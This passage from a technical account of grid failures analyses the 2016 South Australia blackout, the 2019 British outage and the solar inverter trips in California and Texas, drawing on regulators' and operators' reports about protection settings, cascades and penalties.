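The wind farms' losses were mainly a common-cause response. Line faults lowered the voltage across the north of the state, which advanced the counters at each wind farm whether or not turbines at another had stopped. If the five wind farms with a limit of two had kept running at 16:18:08, the Davenport–Mt Lock line would still have faulted, reconnected and faulted again, and the counters at Hornsdale and Snowtown would still have reached six. AEMO did not simulate this exact case, but its recordings support the conclusion because the voltage returned to normal after each of the first five dips, including the one at which those five wind farms cut their output.

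The sustained loss of wind power then caused the interconnector to Victoria to trip, which made this step a trip cascade. When AEMO simulated the loss of the same three transmission lines without the sustained loss of wind power, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria. It stayed connected even when AEMO also removed a fourth line, which the storm damaged only after the blackout, and 200 megawatts of wind power to represent turbines stopping in high winds.

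Without the counters, the interconnector would probably have held. The last simulation does not show this by itself, because keeping all nine wind farms running also removes Mt Millar's loss and the losses from high winds. But those other losses came to only about 105 megawatts, and the simulated grid withstood a loss of 200.

It may have taken both groups of counters to trip the interconnector. The grid remained stable for about six seconds after the first five wind farms had lost most of their output. The later loss, at Hornsdale, Snowtown and Mt Millar, was about 260 megawatts, the largest sudden loss of generation that AEMO had prepared the interconnector to withstand that day. But AEMO had calculated that limit for a grid with all its main lines in service, so it is less certain that the interconnector would have survived the later loss alone.

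The final step was also a cascade, because the separation made the frequency fall, which tripped the gas generators at Torrens Island. Control interaction played no significant part. Two devices that regulate voltage near Adelaide oscillated after the faults, but the oscillation was stable, and AEMO found in simulations that different settings would not have prevented the blackout.

These conclusions depend on AEMO's models, which at first did not match the recordings well. Some wind farms had recovered their power more slowly after each dip than the models predicted. Many of the errors were small, but together they made an important difference to the predicted flow on the interconnector. AEMO corrected them before running its simulations. It also could not rule out that the storm would have blacked out the state later in some other way, although it knew of no damage that would have done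 so.

### Why the limit was missing from the models

When a wind farm applies to connect to the Australian grid, its owner gives AEMO a computer model of the plant, which AEMO uses to simulate the plant's response to faults. Before the blackout, AEMO generally simulated the most severe single faults, those with the lowest voltage and longest duration, because these had caused the most trouble. None of the models from the affected wind farms included the counter, so a simulation of six successive dips would have shown the turbines riding through all of them.

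Tests on the finished plant did not reveal the counter either. Testing ride-through directly means causing a real fault on the network, which puts other customers and equipment at risk, so engineers mostly wait for natural faults and compare the recordings with the model. They can therefore check the model only under conditions that have already occurred. AEMO had received no reports of wind farms failing after repeated dips and knew of no such case abroad. European manufacturers do test single turbines with artificial faults, but AEMO understood that they had not tested several faults in quick succession.

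The owners may have known no more than the operator. At the four wind farms in Besanko's judgment, the turbine manufacturer Suzlon had designed the counter and chosen its setting. The wind farms' owner, the energy company AGL, learned of it only after the blackout. The national rules and the wind farms' performance standards did not specify how many dips a turbine had to survive.

AEMO calls the danger a "type" risk, because wind farms with different owners can use the same mass-produced turbine. AEMO had prepared for the loss of about 260 megawatts from a group of wind farms that shared a transmission line. It had no reason to group wind farms on different lines, because its data did not include the setting they had in common.

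### How quickly the settings changed

On 3 October, five days after the blackout, AEMO began to treat the affected wind farms as a group that could fail together, and it limited their combined output. A wind farm could leave the group once its owner showed that the problem was fixed. Clements Gap left on 10 October, and Hornsdale and the two Snowtown wind farms had left by the next day. By then, according to an AEMO update that month, several operators had raised their limits on repeated ride-through.

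At Hornsdale and Snowtown, the limit on dips within a two-minute period rose from 5 to 20. For turbines with a previous limit of 2, it rose to 6 at some wind farms and to between 15 and 19 at others. AGL took longer than the other owners. AEMO approved AGL's new settings on 23 December, after which the counter stopped a turbine at the seventh dip instead of the third.

The owners told AEMO that they could raise the limits somewhat without damaging the turbines or shortening their lives. The original settings had evidently left a large margin at some wind farms. Changing them cost little compared with a statewide blackout, but nobody responsible for the grid knew before September 2016 that they needed changing.

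On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds, testing the new settings. Every running wind farm whose ride-through limit had previously been two stayed connected. AEMO thinks the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of their turbines.

Some risk remained because several wind farms still had a limit of 10 dips in 30 minutes, and the transmission network had once recorded 11 faults in that time. It is unlikely that all 11 would be deep enough at any one wind farm to count toward the limit. AEMO still did not know how many dips the turbines at three other wind farms could survive. It also placed new restrictions on the interconnector so that its loss alone would not make the frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second, and required a minimum number of synchronous generators to keep running.

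### Who was responsible

AEMO concluded that a control setting that responded to repeated disturbances had led to the blackout. It said that the turbines had ridden through the individual dips and that the variability of wind power had played no material part. AGL replied that its wind farms had performed in accordance with their design, performance standards and licences, and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. Both accounts can be true, because a turbine could meet every written requirement for a single dip and still stop after the third.

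Others asked whether AEMO should have been more cautious. It had assessed the weather at 8:30 that morning, when forecasters expected gusts of up to 120 kilometres per hour, and did not repeat the assessment after they raised the figure to 140. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the national electricity rules, found that AEMO had breached five clauses before the blackout and during the later suspension of the electricity market. According to the AER's *Fact sheet*, one breach was a failure to take all reasonable steps to stay informed of abnormal conditions. But the regulator found that AEMO had not breached its core obligations to run the market and keep the grid secure.

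AEMO argued that a new assessment would not have changed its actions. It also simulated the day as if it had prepared for losing six vulnerable transmission lines at once, and the blackout still occurred. This result supports AEMO's defence on the weather forecast, but it does not show what AEMO could have done if it had known about the counters. Judging by its restrictions of 3 October, it would probably have limited the wind farms' output or the flow on the interconnector.

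In its *South Australian black system review* (2019), the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market rules, treated the blackout as a sign that the national grid faced new and urgent security problems that went beyond the conduct of any one company.

In August 2019, the regulator took four wind farm operators to the Federal Court. InDaily's *SA wind farms face court over 2016 blackout* (2019) quotes the regulator's chair, Paula Conboy, as saying that the operators' alleged failures had "contributed to the black system event" and left AEMO without full information during its response.

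All four cases ended in penalties, which totaled 6.15 million Australian dollars. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin dates the judgments to between December 2020 and June 2022. According to the AER, the operator of Snowtown 2, which comprises the Snowtown North and South wind farms, had to pay 1 million for failing to provide critical information, and three AGL subsidiaries had to pay 3.5 million in total. Utility Magazine's *Pacific Hydro, Hornsdale issued $1.6 million in penalties* gives 1.1 million for the operator of Clements Gap and 550,000 for that of Hornsdale. pv magazine Australia's *Pacific Hydro and Hornsdale to pay over $1.6 million in penalties* reports that Clements Gap had used its unapproved settings for about three years and Hornsdale for about four months.

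AGL's offence was running the turbines with settings that neither AEMO nor the network company had approved in writing. Besanko accepted that the failure was inadvertent and that AGL gained nothing from it. He still treated it as serious, because AEMO calculates the grid's safe limits from information that generators provide.

By the time of the judgment, the regulator had dropped its claims that the counters at three of AGL's wind farms had helped to cause the blackout and that those wind farms had failed to meet their performance standards by ceasing to supply power. The court therefore never decided whether AGL's turbines had caused the blackout. AEMO's simulations could not have settled the question either, because they kept all nine wind farms running at once, and AGL's four accounted for about 183 of the 456 megawatts lost. To find AGL's share of the responsibility, AEMO would have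 had to repeat the simulation with only AGL's turbines still running.

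## Protection that mistakes a grid disturbance for a local disconnection: the 2019 British outage

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and 76 seconds later relays cut off about 1.1 million customers across Britain. The line returned to service automatically after 20 seconds, and its loss did not itself cause a shortage. Supply fell short because an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and a large number of small generators cut their output or tripped. Loss-of-mains protection disconnected many of the small generators even though their local networks were still connected to the main grid. This protection is meant to disconnect a generator only when its local network loses that connection.

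### Inferring a disconnection from the voltage

When a breaker opens between a village and the main grid, a small generator in the village may keep supplying its neighbours and could electrocute someone repairing a wire that should be dead. The isolated section can also drift out of step with the main grid, so that reconnecting it damages equipment. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, gives local network safety as the reason for loss-of-mains protection. The protection relay measures only the voltage at its own generator, so it must infer the disconnection from how that voltage changes.

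One type of relay measures RoCoF, because an isolated section has so little inertia that even a small mismatch between generation and demand changes its frequency quickly. Suppose the village generator produces 1 megawatt and stores 2 megawatt-seconds in its rotor, and the village uses 1 percent more power than the generator produces. The frequency then falls at 0.01 × 50 / (2 × 2) = 0.125 Hz per second, by the formula for RoCoF. Older British relays tripped at this rate, and in 2019 about 2 gigawatts of small generators had them. But the frequency of the whole British grid can fall at the same rate after the loss of one large plant, and a relay in the village cannot distinguish the two cases.

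The other type, vector-shift protection, responds to a sudden jump in the angle of the voltage. When a section separates from the grid, its generator suddenly has to supply a different current, which shifts the angle at its terminals. British relays tripped at a shift of 6 degrees, which is one-sixtieth of a cycle, or a third of a millisecond. A short circuit on a distant transmission line also shifts the angle by suddenly changing how power flows through the network. The shift is usually larger close to the fault and when the fault involves all three phases, according to *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, then the operator of the British grid. About 8.5 gigawatts of small generators had this protection.

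Raising the thresholds prevents false trips but makes real disconnections harder to detect. With a threshold of 1 Hz per second, the mismatch in the village would have to reach 8 percent before the relay tripped. If generation and demand matched exactly, neither type of relay would detect the disconnection at any setting.

Until owners changed their relays, the operator had to keep the grid's frequency from changing as fast as 0.125 Hz per second, either by running more synchronous generators or by limiting the largest single loss of power. National Grid ESO estimated that allowing for one more megawatt of loss took about 20 megawatts of extra synchronous generation, which cost roughly ten times as much as reducing the largest loss by a megawatt, so it usually reduced the loss. This left a thin margin. On 1 July 2019, a cable from Belgium tripped while importing 1,000 megawatts, when rotors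 stored 201 gigawatt-seconds. The formula gives 0.124 Hz per second for that loss. The frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz, as planned.

### From lightning to load shedding

On the afternoon of 9 August, demand on the transmission grid was about 29 gigawatts, and the operator had arranged enough fast reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 megawatts. Thunderstorms were common that day, and two minutes before the outage began, lightning had tripped another high-voltage line, in Northumberland, without loss of generation.

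The timeline below follows National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), except for the time of the trips at 49 Hz, which comes from the operator's simulation.

| Time | Event | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33.49 | Lightning causes a fault on one phase of the Eaton Socon–Wymondley line; relays clear it within 0.074 seconds | |
| 16:52:33 | Small generators trip on vector-shift protection | About 150 MW lost |
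| 16:52:33.73–33.84 | Hornsea wind farm drops from 799 MW to 62 MW | 737 MW lost |
| 16:52:34 | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station trips | 244 MW lost |
| 16:52:34 | More small generators trip on RoCoF protection | About 350 MW lost |
| 16:52:58 | Fast reserves stop the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz | |
| 16:53:18 | Frequency recovers to 49.2 Hz | |
| 16:53:31 | First gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 210 MW lost |
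| About 16:53:40 | Frequency passes 49 Hz; more small generators and some trains disconnect | About 200 MW lost, net |
| 16:53:49.4 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and load shedding begins | 931 MW of demand disconnected |
| 16:53:58 | Staff shut down the second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 MW lost |
| 16:57:15 | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | |
| 17:37 | Local networks finish restoring supply | |

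The first three losses add up to 1,131 megawatts. National Grid ESO puts the energy stored in the grid's rotors at 210 gigawatt-seconds, so the initial rate was

RoCoF = 1.131 × 50 / (2 × 210) = 0.135 Hz per second

This rate is only 8 percent above the relay threshold. With the same stored energy, a loss of 1,050 megawatts would have just reached it. By this calculation, each of the three losses was necessary for the next round of trips. The rate would have been 0.117 Hz per second without the vector-shift trips, 0.106 without the loss of Little Barford, and 0.047 without the loss of Hornsea.

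This margin is within the formula's error. MacIver and colleagues cite an operator estimate of close to 220 gigawatt-seconds at the start of the event, which would lower the calculated rate to 0.129 Hz per second. Batteries had also begun to respond within the first second, and each relay measured the rate at its own location. The operator therefore claimed only that the rate may have exceeded 0.125 Hz per second in some parts of the grid. About 350 megawatts of the 2 gigawatts of generation with these relays disconnected next, which is consistent with that claim, although many of the other generators may not have been running.

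The vector-shift trips were a common-cause response, because the fault directly shifted the voltage angle. The RoCoF trips were the next step of a trip cascade. They removed 350 megawatts after 1,131 had already been lost, a gain of 350/1,131, or 0.31. At a constant gain, another 108 megawatts would have tripped next, then 34, and so on. The timeline shows no such trips, even though the combined loss of 1,481 megawatts corresponds to a frequency fall of 0.176 Hz per second. Presumably, most relays with the sensitive setting had already tripped or belonged to generators that were not running.

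The next step had a higher gain. After the first gas turbine at Little Barford disconnected, removing 210 megawatts, the frequency fell to 49 Hz and a net 200 megawatts more disconnected. The ratio of the second loss to the first gives a gain of about 0.95, or 0.65 if the first loss also includes a slow decline of about 100 megawatts that the operator could not explain. Load shedding then stopped the cascade, although small generators on the disconnected networks also went offline, which offset well over half of the reduction in demand.

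### Hornsea: a voltage oscillation inside a wind farm

Hornsea One, 120 kilometres off the Yorkshire coast, was still under construction in August 2019, with a declared capability of 800 of its planned 1,200 megawatts. Long alternating-current cables connect it to the shore, with equipment along the way to supply or absorb reactive power. The voltage dip at its connection point was mild. The nearest monitor was out of service, but at a substation about as far from the fault electrically, the voltage on one phase fell by 21 percent for 80 milliseconds.

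Ørsted, the wind farm's operator, describes the next third of a second in a report that National Grid ESO reproduces. Hornsea first responded correctly by supplying reactive power to raise the voltage. It then absorbed more than 300 megavars (the unit of reactive power), supplied reactive power again, and then absorbed about 560 megavars. Meanwhile, its active power dropped from 799 to 400 megawatts and recovered.

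The last swing pulled the voltage on the wind farm's internal cables down from 34 kilovolts to about 20. The turbines' controls still targeted full power, which takes about 1.7 times the normal current at that voltage. Overcurrent protection shut down the turbines in two of the wind farm's three sections within 107 milliseconds. The protection prevented damage to the generators, so changing it would not have removed the cause.

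Ørsted attributed the swings to "an insufficiently damped electrical resonance" that the fault had set off. A transformer and one of the offshore circuits were out of service, which left the wind farm's internal network weak. The turbines used the manufacturer's standard settings. Ørsted first suspected the onshore equipment that regulates reactive power, but concluded that it had worked as designed.

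Ofgem similarly found that the onshore control system had responded properly to the dip. It found that the turbine controllers had reacted incorrectly to the offshore voltage swings, which made the combined system unstable. This description matches a control interaction within one plant. Confirming it would require a simulation that holds either the onshore controls or the turbine controls constant.

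One warning came ten minutes before the lightning, when a 2 percent change in voltage made Hornsea's reactive power oscillate, although the oscillation died away. Modelling by Ørsted and the manufacturer had also shown problems with voltage control at the full 1,200 megawatts, and the companies had planned a software update for 13 August. Ofgem found that they had not discussed these problems with the grid operator. Their simulations had not predicted instability at 799 megawatts, or a shutdown at any output.

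Ørsted installed the update to the turbine control software on 10 August, the day after the outage, to improve the response to disturbances on a weak network. The company also reconfigured the wind farm's network, and reported stable behaviour afterwards. But Ofgem criticised the operator for letting the wind farm return to service before anyone had established the root cause, and while Hornsea was still being tested for compliance.

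### Little Barford: three speed readings that disagreed

The steam turbine at Little Barford tripped for a separate technical reason. After the lightning fault, the readings from its three independent speed sensors differed by more than the control system allowed, so the controller shut the turbine down. RWE, the station's owner, first suspected the backup power supplies, whose alarms had come first, but found that they had worked properly. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the fault had caused the discrepancy, although neither it nor RWE had established how.

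Excess steam pressure caused the later losses at the station. Exhaust heat from its two gas turbines makes steam for the steam turbine. When the steam turbine stopped, the steam had to bypass it and flow directly to the condenser. Pressure in the bypass rose too high, and after almost a minute the first gas turbine shut down automatically. The pressure kept rising, so staff shut down the second by hand. The station's failure began within about a second of the lightning and was still removing power from the grid more than 80 seconds later.

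RWE could match Little Barford's clock to the operator's only to within half a second. MacIver and colleagues chose the match that best fitted the recorded frequency, which puts the opening of the steam turbine's breaker at 16:52:34.47. On that timing, RWE's log puts the station's first alarm about 0.2 seconds before the lightning fault, so at least one of the clocks or estimates must be slightly wrong. This leaves some doubt about the order of events in the first second, when Little Barford's loss is supposed to have pushed the grid past the RoCoF threshold.

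### Whether the coincidence was bad luck

National Grid ESO called the losses at Hornsea and Little Barford independent, and "extremely rare and unexpected". It counted those two losses and the vector-shift trips as three separate events that coincided. The British security standard requires the grid to withstand one such event at a time. The operator's simulations indicate that the grid would have withstood a loss of 1,000 megawatts.

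The failures at Hornsea and Little Barford shared a trigger, though they were independent in the sense that Hornsea's controllers did not affect Little Barford's speed sensors. If each plant had a hidden weakness that only a nearby fault could expose, a single fault could expose both, so the plants were much more likely to fail together than two plants that break down at random times. The two plants and the vector-shift relays meet the test for a common-cause response, even though they failed through three different mechanisms.

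Ofgem also found that a single fault could have caused a loss of similar size without any plant malfunctioning. Near Saltend, on the Humber estuary, a pair of circuits on shared towers connected generators supplying 969 megawatts. The operator had limited them to that output so that their loss alone would not exceed the RoCoF threshold. A fault on both circuits would have disconnected these generators and tripped small generators on vector-shift protection. Together these losses would have exceeded the threshold and tripped further generators, bringing the total loss to at least 1,600 megawatts. The operator did not consider itself obliged to prepare for the loss of small generators, and prepared for it only when the risk was high or the cost seemed justified.

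### Counting generators that nobody was watching

The figures of 150 and 350 megawatts for the small generators are uncertain estimates. Most local network companies recorded generation only every half hour, so their data could not show which generators tripped in a particular second. The companies reported a combined loss of 462 megawatts during the event but often could not tell which type of protection had operated. The operator saw the flow from the transmission grid into local networks increase by about 500 megawatts. It used simulations to estimate that vector-shift trips caused 150 megawatts of this increase, and it attributed the rest to RoCoF trips.

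The operator estimated from its model of the recorded frequency that the RoCoF loss was 430 megawatts. MacIver and colleagues also needed a loss of at least 430 megawatts to reproduce the initial fall. A loss of 430 megawatts would raise the gain of that round to 0.38. They note that vector-shift protection may have tripped more generators and RoCoF protection fewer. If each had accounted for 250 of the 500 megawatts, the gain would be 0.20.

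A week after the outage, the summary of National Grid ESO's *Interim Report into the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection (LFDD)* (2019) attributed the whole loss of about 500 megawatts to the lightning strike and called the loss normal, although the body of the report also mentioned the rapid fall in frequency. Three weeks later, the final report divided the loss into vector-shift trips and RoCoF trips. This distinction affects the remedy, because more inertia could have prevented the RoCoF trips but would have done little about the vector-shift trips.

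Ofgem estimated that small generators lost between 1,300 and 1,500 megawatts over the whole event, including those that went offline during load shedding. Hornsea and Little Barford together lost 1,378 megawatts, so the small generators may have contributed more to the shortage than the two plants that dominated the official account.

The small generators' trips at 49 Hz were the least expected. After a similar outage in 2008, the industry changed its rules to keep small generators generally connected down to about 47 Hz, but for many existing plants this was only a recommendation. Ofgem suspected that some owners had never changed their settings. It had also received information that some inverters might have manufacturers' settings that neither the network companies nor the owners knew about, much like the ride-through counters in South Australia.

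### What would have prevented load shedding

MacIver and colleagues reproduced the event in a simulation and removed one problem at a time. They estimated that the fast reserves had delivered about 260 megawatts less than contracted.

| Change in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Batteries deliver in full (62 MW more) | Load shedding still occurs, but later |
| Batteries and other continuously acting fast reserves deliver in full (120 MW more) | Frequency bottoms out at about 48.87 Hz, with no load shedding |
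| All contracted reserves deliver in full (about 260 MW more) | Frequency stays above 49 Hz |
| No trips at 49 Hz | Frequency very narrowly stays above 48.8 Hz |
| No vector-shift trips | Frequency stays above 49.5 Hz |

Removing the vector-shift trips had the largest effect, even though they accounted for only 150 megawatts. Without them, the simulated grid did not reach the RoCoF threshold, so the next 430 megawatts also stayed connected.

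Ofgem also criticised the reserve providers but did not believe that better delivery would have prevented load shedding. It gave no calculation for this, so the simulation is the stronger evidence, at least for the case in which all the reserves delivered in full. The results for the vector-shift and 49 Hz trips are less certain because the model treats the grid as a single rotor and both results depend on whether the frequency narrowly crossed a relay threshold.

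### Trains that shut themselves down

Local networks restored all supplies within 45 minutes, but rail disruption continued into Saturday. The overhead lines had stayed live, but about 60 commuter trains stopped when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, because their own protection shut down the equipment that draws power from the line. The frequency was below 49 Hz for 16 seconds. The trains were of two related types, built by Siemens and operated by Govia Thameslink Railway.

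According to the train operator's report, the specification required the trains to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz, but Siemens had designed them according to a note in a European standard that permits trains to disconnect their drives at 49 Hz. The trains were also supposed to recover after a restart. Drivers restarted about half of them in roughly ten minutes each, but a recent software version had removed the driver's ability to clear a permanent lockout. The roughly 30 trains with that version each needed a technician with a laptop, and only 17 technicians were available at first. Ofgem gives lower figures of 29 trains stranded, 22 of them locked out.

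The stranded trains blocked the lines into St Pancras and King's Cross. Passengers had to leave 23 trains between stations, and the railway cancelled 371 services. The shutdown slightly helped the grid by reducing demand when supply was short. The trains' protection was another common-cause response, since a fleet shared the same setting. A software update meant to improve the trains made the consequences worse. Siemens began work on a patch to let the trains restart themselves once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

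### Ofgem's findings

Hornsea's owner and RWE each agreed to pay 4.5 million pounds into a voluntary redress fund. British rules require a large generator to stay connected through a transmission fault and to recover at least 90 percent of its output within half a second. Hornsea's owner accepted that the wind farm had not met this requirement, and both companies acknowledged contributing to the outage. Two local network companies paid a combined 1.5 million pounds for reconnecting customers before the operator told them to. The payments settled the cases without a formal legal finding.

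Ofgem identified no failure by the grid operator that contributed to the outage, but it found weaknesses in how the operator checked new plants. For Hornsea, the operator relied heavily on the owner's own certification, despite the complexity of the connection, and had a limited understanding of how the onshore and offshore controls worked together. Ofgem also thought the operator should have raised the danger from small generators sooner.

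### Changing the relay settings

The industry already knew that loss-of-mains relays were too sensitive. The rules had barred vector-shift protection on newly connected generators since February 2018. In May 2019, three months before the outage, the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme began paying owners of existing generators to remove vector-shift protection and raise their RoCoF settings to 1 Hz per second, or 0.5 Hz per second for thermal generators.

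With the energy stored on 9 August, the grid would have had to lose 8,400 megawatts for its frequency to fall at 1 Hz per second, or 4,200 megawatts for it to fall at 0.5 Hz per second. A loss of 1,050 megawatts was enough to reach the old setting. The new settings would have prevented the RoCoF trips by a wide margin. Removing the vector-shift relays would also have kept the initial loss below 1,000 megawatts.

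MacIver and colleagues cite Energy Networks Association figures showing that, by July 2020, the programme had changed more than 4,000 installations with a combined capacity of almost 8 gigawatts. The total at risk was about 11 gigawatts, and the programme was due to finish in 2022. Because participation was voluntary, MacIver and colleagues warned that some sensitive relays might remain and urged the operator to include them in its calculations. The new RoCoF settings would not stop generators from tripping at 49 Hz, which depends on a separate setting. Ofgem therefore asked the industry to consider extending the programme to all small generators that had disconnected unexpectedly.

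## Measuring voltage and frequency in milliseconds: solar inverter trips in North America

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line, and solar plants across a wide area reduced their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts. Relays cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds without disconnecting any of the plants from the grid. Most of the power was lost because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped, although the frequency of the western North American grid never fell below 59.867 Hz. Unlike the British RoCoF relays of 2019, which responded to a real change in frequency, these inverters responded to a measurement error.

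### How a jump in angle becomes a false frequency

Frequency is clearly defined only for a wave that repeats. The voltage on an undisturbed grid repeats almost perfectly, so any sound method of measuring its frequency gives the same answer. A fault can shift the wave abruptly within a single cycle, and the frequency an inverter measures then depends on its method and how long it measures.

Suppose the voltage angle jumps back by 20 degrees while the grid keeps running at exactly 60 Hz. Twenty degrees is one-eighteenth of a cycle. An inverter measures the change in angle over 16.7 milliseconds, the normal length of one cycle, and finds that the wave has completed only 17/18 of a cycle. It therefore calculates a frequency of 60 × 17/18 = 56.7 Hz, which is 3.3 Hz too low. In general,

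False change in frequency = jump in degrees / (360 × measuring time in seconds)

The same jump gives very different readings over different measuring times.

| Measuring time | False change | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Half a cycle (8.3 milliseconds) | −6.7 Hz | 53.3 Hz |
| One cycle (16.7 milliseconds) | −3.3 Hz | 56.7 Hz |
| Six cycles (100 milliseconds) | −0.56 Hz | 59.44 Hz |
| One second | −0.06 Hz | 59.94 Hz |

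Two methods can give different frequencies even when both measure over about one cycle. An inverter could instead time the interval between two points where the voltage rises through zero. The jump stretches that interval to 17.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to 56.8 Hz.

When the grid voltage's phase angle suddenly falls back by 20 degrees, a phase-locked loop lowers its frequency estimate until its own angle has fallen back by the same amount, which takes no fixed time. If the loop catches up in 10 milliseconds, its estimate is 5.6 Hz too low on average. If it takes 100 milliseconds, the average error is only 0.56 Hz. A fast loop therefore corrects its angle sooner but misreads the frequency by more. The designer can avoid this conflict by keeping the loop fast and filtering or delaying the frequency signal sent to the protection.

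If frequency really dropped 3.3 Hz in one cycle, it would be falling at 200 Hz per second, more than 30 times as fast as in the South Australia collapse. The frequency of a large grid cannot fall that quickly, so having protection wait a fraction of a second before acting on such a reading adds little risk.

### The Blue Cut Fire

The Blue Cut Fire began in the Cajon Pass at 10:36 a.m. and spread towards five high-voltage lines. It caused 15 faults that day, four of which led to a loss of solar power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) focuses on the largest loss, 1,178 megawatts at 11:45 a.m., which followed a short circuit between two phases of a line. This kind of fault moves the voltages of the two phases towards each other, which makes the jump in phase angle especially large.

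About 700 megawatts of the loss came from inverters set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. That delay is shorter than one cycle, so a single distorted wave was enough to trip them. By the formula above, an 18-degree jump measured over one cycle gives a reading of 57 Hz. Manufacturers fed voltage recordings from substations into their equipment to find out what the inverters had measured. One model calculated a frequency very close to the 57 Hz setting.

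The setting came from a misreading of PRC-024-2, NERC's standard for generator protection, which defines a range of voltage and frequency within which relays must not trip a plant. For the western grid, its table lists "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. NERC meant that a plant was allowed to trip there if its equipment needed protection, but many manufacturers thought it had to. As a result, many inverters in California had the same threshold, much as small generators in Germany did under a rule that required them to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. For the eastern grid, the table gives 57.8 Hz, which a 13-degree phase jump would reach.

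Once they knew what to look for, Southern California Edison (the local utility) and CAISO (the state's grid operator) found more cases. NERC lists eleven losses of solar power between August 2016 and May 2017, ranging from 30 to 1,178 megawatts. All ten faults with a recorded duration cleared in less than 3.5 cycles, so the line protection had worked as it should.

The remedy was a setting that made the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. In June 2017, NERC sent plant owners an alert that required a reply but did not require them to follow its recommendations. NERC and WECC, the regional reliability body for the western grid, then studied the next large event, in October 2017. According to their *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), the replies showed that over 6,200 megawatts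 of solar plants, or 37 percent of the inverter capacity reported, could trip on a false frequency. One manufacturer had made all of the affected inverters. By the October event, it had changed the setting on more than 97 percent of its transmission-connected solar inverters in CAISO's area, and no inverter tripped on frequency.

### Momentary cessation and the slow return

About 450 megawatts of the Blue Cut loss came from momentary cessation, in which inverters temporarily stop injecting current. Most inverters on the transmission grid at the time did this when the voltage at their terminals fell below 90 percent of normal or rose above 110 percent. Some manufacturers called this ride-through, although the grid loses the inverter's power until the current resumes.

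About 100 more megawatts tripped because of excessive current on the direct-current side after the inverters had entered momentary cessation. The manufacturers had not found the reason when NERC published its report. The three rounded figures add up to more than 1,178 megawatts. They come from readings taken about every four seconds, which miss any inverter that stops and recovers between two readings, so the real loss may have been larger.

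After the voltage returns, an inverter typically waits between 50 milliseconds and one second before raising its output gradually. At Blue Cut, output took about two minutes to return. The inverters that had tripped stayed off for about five minutes, a delay recommended in IEEE 1547, the standard for generators on local networks. Three plants that had lost a combined 400 megawatts did not return until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to limit their output.

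The speed of the return matters more than the word "momentary" suggests. If 450 megawatts comes back steadily over two minutes, other sources must supply 27 gigawatt-seconds of energy in the meantime, compared with about 0.1 gigawatt-seconds if it comes back over half a second.

WECC simulated a severe fault at a large substation near Los Angeles on a day of record solar output. The voltage fell below 90 percent at plants producing about 7,200 megawatts. If they all tripped, the frequency dropped to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to start load shedding, which cuts off customers. If they all entered momentary cessation and recovered within a second, it dropped only to about 59.84 Hz. In a simulation by Southern California Edison, which used different assumptions about generators and customers' equipment, the frequency fell no lower than 59.62 Hz even when all the affected plants tripped, so load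 shedding would not have started. NERC considered it highly unlikely that all the plants would trip, since inverters don't generally trip as soon as the voltage falls below 90 percent.

NERC at first recommended that inverters restore their output within five seconds, to protect the frequency. Later simulations showed signs of stability problems over a wide area when the delay was longer than half a second. NERC and WECC therefore shortened the recommended time to half a second and advised against any momentary cessation at new plants.

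Many existing plants could eliminate momentary cessation with only a change of settings. NERC and WECC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* (2019) includes replies from owners of more than 13,500 megawatts of solar plants. About 9,700 megawatts used momentary cessation, and owners said they could eliminate it at 5,200 of those. Of the remaining 4,500 megawatts, about 2,500 already stopped injecting current only when the voltage fell to 40 percent or lower, so a distant fault would rarely affect them. The other 2,000 or so would still stop during milder dips.

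### The later disturbances

NERC continued to investigate these events with the regional reliability bodies. NERC and WECC's *San Fernando Disturbance* (2020) covers another event in California. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) covers the first large event of this kind outside California. The table lists the disturbances up to that point. For days with two faults, it gives the loss after each.

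| Disturbance | Solar power lost | Initiating fault | Main causes of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon 2 Fire, 9 October 2017 | 682 MW, then 937 MW | Wildfire; short circuits between two phases of a 220-kilovolt line and, 134 seconds later, of a 500-kilovolt line | Trips on brief overvoltage; momentary cessation |
| Angeles Forest, 20 April 2018 | 877 MW | Failed splice on a 500-kilovolt line, which dropped one conductor onto another | Momentary cessation; trips on abnormal voltage or current |
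| Palmdale Roost, 11 May 2018 | 711 MW | Bird-nest material on a 500-kilovolt line; one phase short-circuited to earth | Momentary cessation; trips on abnormal voltage or current |
| San Fernando, 7 July 2020 | 205 MW, then 1,000 MW | Fallen wire on a pair of 230-kilovolt circuits; the second fault came when operators switched one back on | Momentary cessation; slow recovery; trips on overcurrent |
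| Odessa, 9 May 2021 | 1,112 MW | Failed surge arrester at a gas-fired power station | Loss of synchronism; trips on brief overvoltage; momentary cessation |

Relays cleared all of these faults normally, within about three cycles. Demand on local networks also appeared to rise in the two 2018 events, by 130 and 100 megawatts. NERC and WECC attribute this to small generators that tripped or stopped injecting current, though they could only estimate the amount.

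How much each cause contributed is often uncertain. At San Fernando, investigators could assign causes to only 648 of the 1,000 megawatts. Momentary cessation accounted for 434 megawatts, inverter trips for 69, and other reductions, mainly slow recovery, for 145. Many of the plants had stored their output only once a minute or once every five minutes, which NERC and WECC called useless for this kind of analysis.

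### Voltage spikes, lost synchronism and slow plant controllers

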